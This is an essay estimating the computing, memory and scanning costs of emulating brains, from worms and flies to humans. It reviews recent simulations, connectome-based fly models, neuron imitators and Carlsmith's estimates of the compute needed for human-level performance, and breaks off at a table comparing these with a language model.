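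| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory for synapses | Hardware needed, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 7,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.1 megabytes | One GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 50 million | 4 × 10¹² | 0.8 gigabytes | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.1 to 1 trillion | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 2 to 16 terabytes | Small cluster |
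| Human | 86 billion | 170 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | Large cluster |

The simpler case needs less computing, but probably only by a small factor, because synapses account for most of the computing there too. Neither case is an upper limit, because both leave out neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

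A phone has enough computing power to emulate the worm neuron by neuron, and computers have been fast enough for many years. So the obstacle to a faithful emulation must be that we don't know enough about the worm.

### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

The five-compartment human model needs about 200,000 H100s, each doing about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At the H100's headline speed, 14,000 would be enough, but the chip can't reach that speed when simulating a brain's sparse connections. The same limit would apply to Byrnes's gaming card.

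Reading the data from memory would take many more chips than doing the arithmetic. The program has to read 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 reads roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so the reading would take about 9 million chips. Most of their arithmetic units would be idle for lack of data.

Nearly all of that reading is unnecessary. If neurons fire about once a second, a synapse receives no spike in 9,999 of every 10,000 updates, and its state drifts back to rest along a known curve. An *event-driven* program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far it has recovered. This takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of 80,000 per second, and reduces the computation for the synapses from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

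Neuron updates are harder to skip because Hodgkin-Huxley channels change continuously, so the neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With these operation counts, that limits the overall saving to a factor of about 47, although Zanichelli and colleagues put it at several orders of magnitude. They also warn that the saving shrinks in densely connected networks that spike a lot, where keeping track of events takes substantial computation itself.

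In an event-driven program, going from 5 compartments per neuron to 300 would multiply the total computation by more than 50. Dettmers's point about computation in dendrites is therefore a bigger problem for an efficient emulation than for an inefficient one.

With the arithmetic reduced this far, about 5,000 H100s could do it, but an idle synapse still takes up memory. The 2.7 petabytes in the table would fill 34,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A model that forms lasting memories has to store about twice as much per synapse, but storing some of the numbers at 16 bits instead of 32 would keep the total to about 3.5 petabytes, or a little over 40,000 chips. If the weakest synapses could also be deleted, one or two petabytes might be enough, which would take between 10,000 and 25,000 chips. Nobody has shown that a brain model would still work after such a cut.

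At a rental price of around $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 to 40,000 chips cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour of one simulated person's time. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip has nearly four times the memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes. That many chips would make up a bit less than a third of the 100-megawatt site described earlier and draw as much power as well over a million brains. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, similarly wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something on the order of an entire data centre.

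These numbers hold only if the chips can exchange spikes fast enough. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of that traffic from a simulation the size of a human brain on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The program ran as nearly 300,000 parallel copies, and each had to send messages averaging 357 bytes to about 19,000 others. Network links work best with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, so sending each message separately would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

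The simulation program exploits the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. In the model, a message is due an average of 76 time steps after the spike, so the program can hold it and bundle it with others going to the same destination. This made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

The same network limits how much faster than a human brain an emulation could run. In real time, each 100-microsecond step has to be calculated and communicated within 100 microseconds. At a hundred times human speed, only one microsecond is available, and a message on LineShine takes slightly longer than that to make a single hop between machines. Adding chips wouldn't shorten this delay, because it comes from the network.

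Emulation depends most on memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips, which have improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates make arithmetic 59,000 times as fast, memory 110 times and links between chips 29 times. So a forecast that follows the price of arithmetic, as Moravec's and Bostrom's did, will be too optimistic about emulation.

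Engineers have built chips for event-driven work. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

### What the largest simulations have done

*Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, February 2007) announced a simulation on the scale of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, which has roughly 8 million neurons. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), IBM's model had 6,300 synapses per neuron and ran on a BlueGene/L computer with 4,096 processors. In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons, using most of Fugaku, a supercomputer with more than 158,000 nodes. The two simulations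 had similar numbers of neurons, but the second needed more computing because it modeled each neuron as a branching tree instead of a single point.

| Computer | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | About 2,500 |
| Cluster of 14,012 GPUs, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | About 120 |
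| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported |

According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the Fugaku team built a simulated cortex of 86 linked regions using the Allen Institute's data on cell types and connections between regions in real mice. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller than this one.

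Even this model has simplified dendrites. Neulite's *Publication* page, which describes the software that ran the model, lists the neuron type as "perisomatic". In the Allen Institute's models of that type, the active ion channels are near the cell body and the dendrites conduct signals passively. So a neuron can have hundreds of compartments and still not produce dendritic spikes, which are the main reason for having so many compartments.

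Arkhipov also told GeekWire that the simulation left out changes in the connections, the effects of neuromodulators, and detailed input from the senses. He warned that a model can run well and still be incomplete or wrong. The team had tested only whether a simulation of this size was technically feasible. Arkhipov thought a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku.

The run also allows a rough check on the estimates. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it. If each simulated second took 32 seconds at that speed, it required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A human brain has some 9,500 times as many neurons, so the same kind of model would need around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to run in real time. This is within a factor of five of the roadmap's 10²² for compartments and ion channels, but more than a hundred times the figure for five compartments. The computer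 would have to sustain this speed, and real programs usually run well below a machine's peak. On Fugaku, the simulation ran at under 2 percent of peak.

The human-sized networks are much cruder. In late 2025, researchers at Germany's Jülich research centre reported that their software could scale to about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the JUPITER supercomputer, roughly the size of the human cortex. Feng and colleagues' LineShine run also had about 100 trillion synapses, but with 86 billion neurons, as many as the whole human brain.

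To build the model, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used brain scans to estimate how much grey matter each contained and how strongly the blocks were connected. These scans don't show individual neurons or synapses. The program gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, wired them up according to a standard circuit plan, and chose the strength and delay of each synapse at random. The synapses never changed, because they judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set learning rules for a whole brain.

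The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak speed of the 18,432 nodes it used, because so little of the work is arithmetic. Feng and colleagues measured how well the program scaled to more nodes, but they don't report how fast it ran relative to real time.

They also did little to check the model against a brain. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the cortical area that handles touch, under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings, and described the normal pattern as steadier. They didn't compare the spikes with recordings from living neurons, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals from functional brain scans.

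One method for saving memory is to regenerate the model's synapses instead of storing them. The connections are random draws that never change, so a program can keep the starting number of its random-number generator and produce the same synapses again whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. Regenerating synapses wouldn't work for a real person's connectome, because no short formula can reproduce it. These demonstrations partly avoid the hardest part of the hardware problem, storing each synapse, because their synapses carry no information about a particular brain.

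A network can therefore have as many neurons as a human brain and still have no human abilities. The LineShine model has received no sensory input and learned nothing, and its wiring within each block is a statistical guess. These runs do show that computers can simulate a network of this size.

### Imitating a single neuron

The amount of computing a detailed neuron model needs would matter less if a smaller program could do the same job. This is Moravec's compiler idea applied to a single cell, and researchers have had some success with it.

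In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes into the simulated cell's synapses and trained the networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven hidden layers predicted it very well. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors, which pass more current once a stretch of dendrite is already excited, produce much of the cell's complicated behaviour.

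The size of a network that imitates a neuron depends on how well the network's design suits the job, as well as on how complicated the neuron is. The seven layers therefore don't by themselves show that a neuron is as complicated as a deep network, though many people read them that way. The deep network had millions of adjustable numbers and probably needed more operations than the simulation it imitated, though it may still run faster on chips built for such networks.

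Aaron Spieler and colleagues later designed a better imitator, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron. It adds up its inputs branch by branch and keeps a small set of internal numbers that fade at different rates, roughly as charge and calcium do in a real cell. It matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If the program uses each of them once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, a brain's worth of such neurons would need

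86 billion × 10,000 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

This is about an eighth of the computing that the five-compartment model needs without event-driven synapses. The figure includes combining the inputs, but the simulated cell had only about 1,300 inputs, and a real cortical neuron can have several times as many.

A better design cut the computation for the same neuron at least a hundredfold. This is good evidence that counting a cell's compartments and channels can greatly overstate the computation needed to reproduce what the cell does.

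One reason for caution is that both imitators learned from a simulation, so they inherit any errors it makes about living cells. The simulated cell also came from a rat. A 2024 preprint by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, which used a similar method, found human pyramidal neurons significantly harder to imitate, largely because their dendrites have more surface area and branch differently. Finally, the simulated cell had fixed synapses, so the imitators don't show how much computing is needed for learning.

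The accuracy scores also understate the effect of small errors. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a model of it wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of those silent milliseconds, it produces two false spikes for every real one. Whether a network of such models would behave normally depends on how the errors combine, which a test on one neuron can't measure.

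Each Expressive Leaky Memory neuron represents one cell, so a program emulating the whole brain would need 86 billion of them and would still have to send spikes from each to thousands of others. Moravec imagined a compiler that would save more computing by replacing whole groups of neurons with a few lines of code. To train such a replacement the way Beniaguev and his colleagues trained theirs, researchers would first need an accurate simulation of the group.

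## Whether a wiring diagram and neuron models are enough to specify a brain

Moravec expected a neuron-level copy to be simple to specify "if we had good models for neurons and a wiring diagram". Biologists have had a wiring diagram for one species of worm since 1986 and for an adult fruit fly's whole brain since 2024, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of either animal. The diagrams are good for predicting which neurons take part in a behaviour, but they contain little of the other information a programmer needs: how easily each cell fires, which chemicals pass between cells that share no synapse, and how synapses change with experience.

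### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing cells by hand on printed electron-microscope images. Their diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). The diagram combined parts of five worms, but biologists have since made about ten maps from individual animals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

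Modellers don't know enough about the worm, partly because its cells are hard to measure. To record from a cell precisely, a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to the cell, which can't be done while the worm is crawling. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, had recordings for only a small share of the worm's ion channels and inferred the rest from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't react to touch.

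Other missing information isn't in the wiring at all. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) bred worms whose neurons respond to light, activated the neurons one at a time, and filmed the calcium in the others, which rises when a cell becomes active. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and signals often travelled differently than a model based on the anatomy predicted. One reason was neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift from the neuron that releases them to cells it has no synapse with. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence. The map of measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

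The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have so far identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. A diagram of synapses therefore doesn't fully specify even a nervous system of 302 neurons. But a better scan could show which cells make which peptides and receptors, and a programmer could add them to the model without any theory of what the worm is thinking. Randi's result makes the measurement harder but doesn't show that copying is the wrong approach.

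The most advanced worm model is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has detailed multi-compartment models of 136 neurons, a soft simulated body and a three-dimensional space to swim in, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as living worms do. The wiring diagram doesn't include the strength of each connection, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strengths until the simulated neurons were active together in the same combinations as neurons recorded in real worms. The model omits more than half of the worm's neurons and isn't a copy of any individual worm. Its synapses never change, so unlike a living worm, it can't learn that a smell means food.

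The worm may be an unusually hard test for its size. A reader commenting on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that in a network of 100 neurons each cell has its own job and a modeller has to get every one right, while in a network of 100,000 the cells are more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. The results from flies give this argument some support. Most worm neurons also don't appear to spike, so the standard models of spiking cells don't suit them. However, larger brains use neuropeptides too, so the problem of missing chemistry would remain.

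### What researchers predicted from the fly's wiring

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this wiring diagram into a simulation, adding very few other facts. They modeled every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same electrical properties. The more synapses joined two cells, the stronger the effect of one on the other. Each cell excited or inhibited others depending on its chemical transmitter, which software had inferred from the microscope images.

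They then activated the neurons that sense sugar and let the activity spread. The simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to tastes and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a pathway for grooming. These results are impressive for a model in which every cell is the same, and they are the best evidence so far that wiring alone contains much of what a modeller needs. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. The model has no hunger, hormones or memory, and strongly stimulating one set of sensory cells is a poor test of whether it can reproduce activity that a brain sustains by itself.

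Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which has 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. They knew the connections but not the properties of the cells, so they assumed that all cells of one type were alike. They then trained the network to detect motion in videos, adjusting the unknown properties but keeping the wiring fixed. The model's predictions matched recordings from dozens of earlier experiments, although it was trained without any recordings of neurons.

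This worked because biologists already knew what the circuit was for. Hanson's argument for copying was that it wouldn't require such knowledge. If nobody can state a region's function as a training task, researchers would have to measure its cells or fit the model to recordings of their activity.

### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats a banana. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body.

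When the body touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and runs the brain for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Two pairs, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and a third, oDN1, sets the forward speed. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into leg movements, and the cycle repeats.

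Developers had already trained the controllers to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that someone could replace the whole brain model with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) and get much the same video. The video is therefore almost no evidence for or against the accuracy of the brain model.

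Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful than Andregg's post. It compares the descending neurons, of which a fly has over 1,000, to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Staff chose the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity in the video hardly affects what the fly does. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

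Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with a "digital sphinx". Her team connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to the fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate worm motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though the simulated wiring was a worm's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same kind of training, deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for success. Eon's account describes hand-chosen links and controllers that learned by imitation, so the comparison isn't exact. But in both cases a trained component connects the brain to the legs, and good walking may come from that component.

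Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested replacing the real wiring with random wiring as a control in such experiments. If the behaviour persists, it is not evidence about the wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter that the Eon fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

After the release of a male fly's connectome, a second wave of demonstrations connected its wiring to video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* demonstration's creator said that it had trained on a single track, failed on others and made little use of visual input.

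With the new maps, modellers could start to replace the ready-made walking controllers with circuits from an actual fly. The male connectome includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how a fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body.

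### How many neurons to record

Suppose a scan shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B. If B is sluggish, a burst from A might produce five spikes, and if B is excitable it might produce twenty. The scan looks the same in both cases. In a simple model, neuron *i* fires at the rate

*r*ᵢ = *f*(*g*ᵢ × Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, *g*ᵢ is how strongly the cell reacts to input, *b*ᵢ is how excitable it is at rest, and *f* is a curve that stops the rate from falling below zero. Even if the scan gives every *W*, two unknown numbers remain for each neuron, or about 280,000 for the fly.

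In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested whether wiring determines a network's activity when its cell properties are unknown. They trained artificial "student" networks to perform the same task as a "teacher" network. The students had exactly the same wiring as the teacher but had to learn their own cell properties. They could learn the task well and still have quite different activity from the teacher, so wiring and a task together often don't determine what the neurons do. When the students also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons usually matched too.

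The number of neurons to record depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is always some mixture of 20 patterns, recording a few dozen well-chosen cells might be enough. This is the most hopeful theoretical result for copying large brains, because nobody expects to record every neuron in one. But it is optimistic for a living brain, since the student networks had perfect wiring and the right equations. The result doesn't cover a map that has tracing errors or leaves out Randi's drifting peptides. Nobody knows how many independent patterns a human brain produces over a day's work.

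Researchers also need the recordings and the wiring to come from the same animal, and such datasets are rare. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm, and the calcium signals they rely on are usually too slow to show single spikes. In people, researchers can record single cells only in tiny areas, during medical treatment. Recording activity without intervening often isn't enough to determine a model's unknown parameters, so experiments like Randi's, in which researchers activate a cell and see what follows, are valuable.

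### Learning can't be read off a dead brain

To build an emulation that can learn, programmers need rules for how each synapse changes. Some changes last less than a second, others build up over minutes or hours, and over days neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

Any scan fine enough to show synapses destroys the brain, because technicians have to preserve it chemically and then slice or swell it. The scan therefore shows each synapse at only one moment. Someone who had never seen chess couldn't work out how a bishop moves by looking at one photograph of a game. To find a learning rule, researchers need the state of a synapse before and after some known activity.

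Biologists have partial ways around this. In a dish, they can stimulate a cell and measure the same synapse repeatedly, but the stimulation is artificial, and a rule that fits the results may fail in a living animal, where activity is messier. They have also scanned worms at five stages of development to see how wiring changes with age. But these were different worms, so nobody could follow a particular synapse, and wiring varies somewhat even between genetically identical animals.

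Learning can fail while everything else seems normal. A person who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, can talk sensibly and later have no memory of the conversation. Similarly, a brain model with faulty learning rules could closely match a living brain's activity for several minutes. The errors might only show after simulated weeks, which makes testing slow. Sleep, hormones and the production of new proteins also affect memory, so the learning rules may depend on chemistry that simple neuron models leave out.

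The largest gap in the idea that copying needs no theory is that a working copy needs correct learning rules. Bostrom's bottom-up route needed much the same knowledge. Copying is somewhat easier, since it requires knowing what each synapse does but not why the combined changes make an animal cleverer. The rules are also probably similar from person to person, so researchers would have to find them only once, though they would have to scan the wiring of each brain they wanted to copy.

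### What a scan costs

To make most existing maps, technicians cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographed each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traced every cell from slice to slice, and people corrected its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse clearly but reveal little about its chemistry, such as which receptors it has.

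*Expansion microscopy* avoids some of these problems. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls everything apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, so the same scan can show both the wiring and some of the chemistry.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping a neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mammalian neurons are harder to map because they are large and have complicated branches. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, a five-hundredth of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them.

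Estimates of the cost and time needed to map an entire mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion, with the work taking up to 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons estimates $100 million and about five years. That is about $1.40 per neuron, compared with $100 to $300 for Wellcome's proofreading alone.

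Schons gives three reasons for his figure. Expansion microscopy simplifies imaging. Protein "barcodes" developed by the research organisation E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour, so software can match up broken pieces of the same cell. And Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool for tracing neurons, processes about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human checking at $10 each, the rate implied by the labour costs for tracing mouse axons, they would come to $74 million and leave little of his figure for everything else. His figure is possible if the barcodes remove much of the remaining checking, but nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain.

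A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Scaling up gives very different results depending on the starting point:

| Starting point | Main assumption | Result for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, as in zebrafish | Human neurons cost no more than a fish's | $8.6 trillion |
| Wellcome's imaging estimate | Electron microscopes stay as slow and expensive as in 2023 | $480 to $720 billion, before proofreading |
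| Schons's mouse estimate | Cost grows with volume, with no savings from scale | $240 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at a speed already shown on a tiny sample | 0.001 cubic millimetres takes 6.5 hours | 890,000 microscopes for a year |
| The same method with faster optics | Existing optics 56 times as fast can be made sharp enough | 16,000 microscopes for a year, or $3 to $4 billion of equipment |

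The last row covers only the microscopes, not staff, chemicals or tracing, and depends on an instrument that doesn't exist yet. Still, it shows that the cost of imaging could fall within the range of large industrial projects. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would take up between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though software has compressed such images up to 128-fold.

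The worst risk is discovering afterwards that the scan missed something. If the labels left out a receptor that turns out to matter, no one can scan that brain again. Anyone planning a human scan would therefore want a working mouse emulation first, to learn which measurements a copy requires.

Biologists have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, at this level of detail. That piece contained about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

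### Filling the gaps with statistics and recordings

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues (2026) argue in the review *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* that a brain model can be no more accurate than the measurements it is built from. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they propose rating models by how much biological data constrains them instead of by how many neurons they contain. A network of 86 billion neurons with guessed connections would rate poorly by that standard.

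One proposal for a *digital twin* of a person's brain combines electron microscopy of a few small regions, statistics about cell types and connections for larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual's overall anatomy. It doesn't assume that anyone will map every synapse in a person. The twin is meant to represent one living person and to change as new measurements of that person come in. Human-level AI doesn't require this, because a single scan of a dead donor would be enough if the copy could learn. Filling in the larger areas with statistics is a bigger concern, because what a person has learned presumably lies in the details that averaging removes. Two circuits can have the same average number of connections while only one of them encodes any knowledge of chemistry.

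Other researchers skip the wiring and train artificial networks directly on recordings of brain activity. In April 2025, Stanford Medicine (2025) announced such a model of the mouse visual cortex, which can predict responses to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. It was trained on 900 minutes of recordings, according to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, and it predicts the responses of tens of thousands of neurons. It could also infer some of the cells' anatomical features, which suggests it had learned something real about the circuit.

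In similar work, Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network to predict the neurons' future activity. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds before drifting. Some of this failure was unavoidable because the networks received no information about what the worms were sensing.

A good prediction also doesn't show that the model works the way the brain does. Thomas Serre, a computational neuroscientist at Brown University, made this point in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). Like the diary model, these models are simulations, not emulations, and may fail in conditions the recordings didn't cover.

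The largest human project of this kind began in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years, around 140 hours from each of roughly 100 people, and train an AI model on it. Participants' tasks will include watching and describing scenes. Powerful MRI scanners will locate activity to about a millimetre by tracking blood flow and oxygen, and magnetic sensors worn on the head will time it to the millisecond.

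Neither instrument can resolve single neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model that must match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will capture finer detail than either, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This could work to the extent that regularities in brain activity rule out most of the many patterns of neuron activity that would fit the recordings. If 1,600 of the 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre are active, an MRI scanner will give much the same reading whichever 1,600 they are. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, and comparing the model's predictions with recordings from those electrodes would test the idea directly.

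## How much computing human-level performance takes

Simulating every neuron in a human brain, with five compartments per neuron, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's tasks if any method is allowed. Language models now do a good deal of intellectual work on about 10¹² FLOP/s, though they still lack some human abilities.

### Carlsmith's four methods

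Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He defined a task by its inputs and outputs, so a program that produces the right outputs can do the task however it works internally. One of his examples was reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as the average reviewer's.

His main method was the count of signals that Byrnes later used with lower numbers. Spikes arrive at the brain's synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival:

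(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He found this range plausible and thought the reasons for going lower were stronger than the reasons for going higher. Other people had made similar counts since 1989 and got between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all gave each spike a fixed number of operations, which may be a mistake. As Carlsmith pointed out, they differed mostly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assumed.

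A second method was to scale up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec had done with the retina. Carlsmith tried this with the visual cortex and took the result as weak evidence that his range was not far too low. Eric Drexler had used neural networks for image recognition, speech and translation similarly and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough for the whole brain.

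The third method gives a ceiling based on Landauer's limit, the least energy it takes to erase a bit. With 20 watts, the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The brain's energy use limits how many bits it can erase per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that limit. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument airtight, but he thought it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more.

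The last method compares communication in brains and computers. AI Impacts estimated how fast signals cross the brain's network of connections, then looked at how much arithmetic computers do for the same amount of traffic. This gave an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith reported this estimate without vetting it.

Overall, he put the chance that human-level performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

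Carlsmith compared his project to studying an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Paul Christiano told him that the brain may leave less room for improvement than the comparison suggests, because he expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources.

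Carlsmith's central estimate is 14,000 times smaller than the estimate for detailed emulation, partly because he counts operations only when a spike arrives at a synapse. An event-driven emulation also updates synapses only when spikes arrive, but it still needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly all of it to simulate the neurons' ion channels. Someone who only wants human-level performance on tasks can replace the simulated channels with a simpler rule if the results are just as good.

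### What a language model needs

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter.

The French company Mistral has published enough about its largest model to work out an example. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network that selects some groups of parameters for each piece of text and leaves the rest idle. So each token takes

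2 × 49 billion ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

and ten tokens a second take 10¹² FLOP/s. Ten tokens a second is about 400 words a minute, much faster than people talk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion active parameters for the version that Mistral released at the end of October, which hardly changes the result.

This leaves out *attention*, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from the most relevant. In the standard design it takes roughly

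4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

operations, where the width is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a width of 8,000. With 10,000 earlier tokens, attention takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, a fifth as much as the parameters do. With a million, the most that Large 4 accepts, it would take 2 × 10¹² FLOP, or twenty times as much as the parameters. Designers have found ways to reduce this, but long documents still cost more per token than short ones.

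| What the computer does | FLOP/s | Compared with Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
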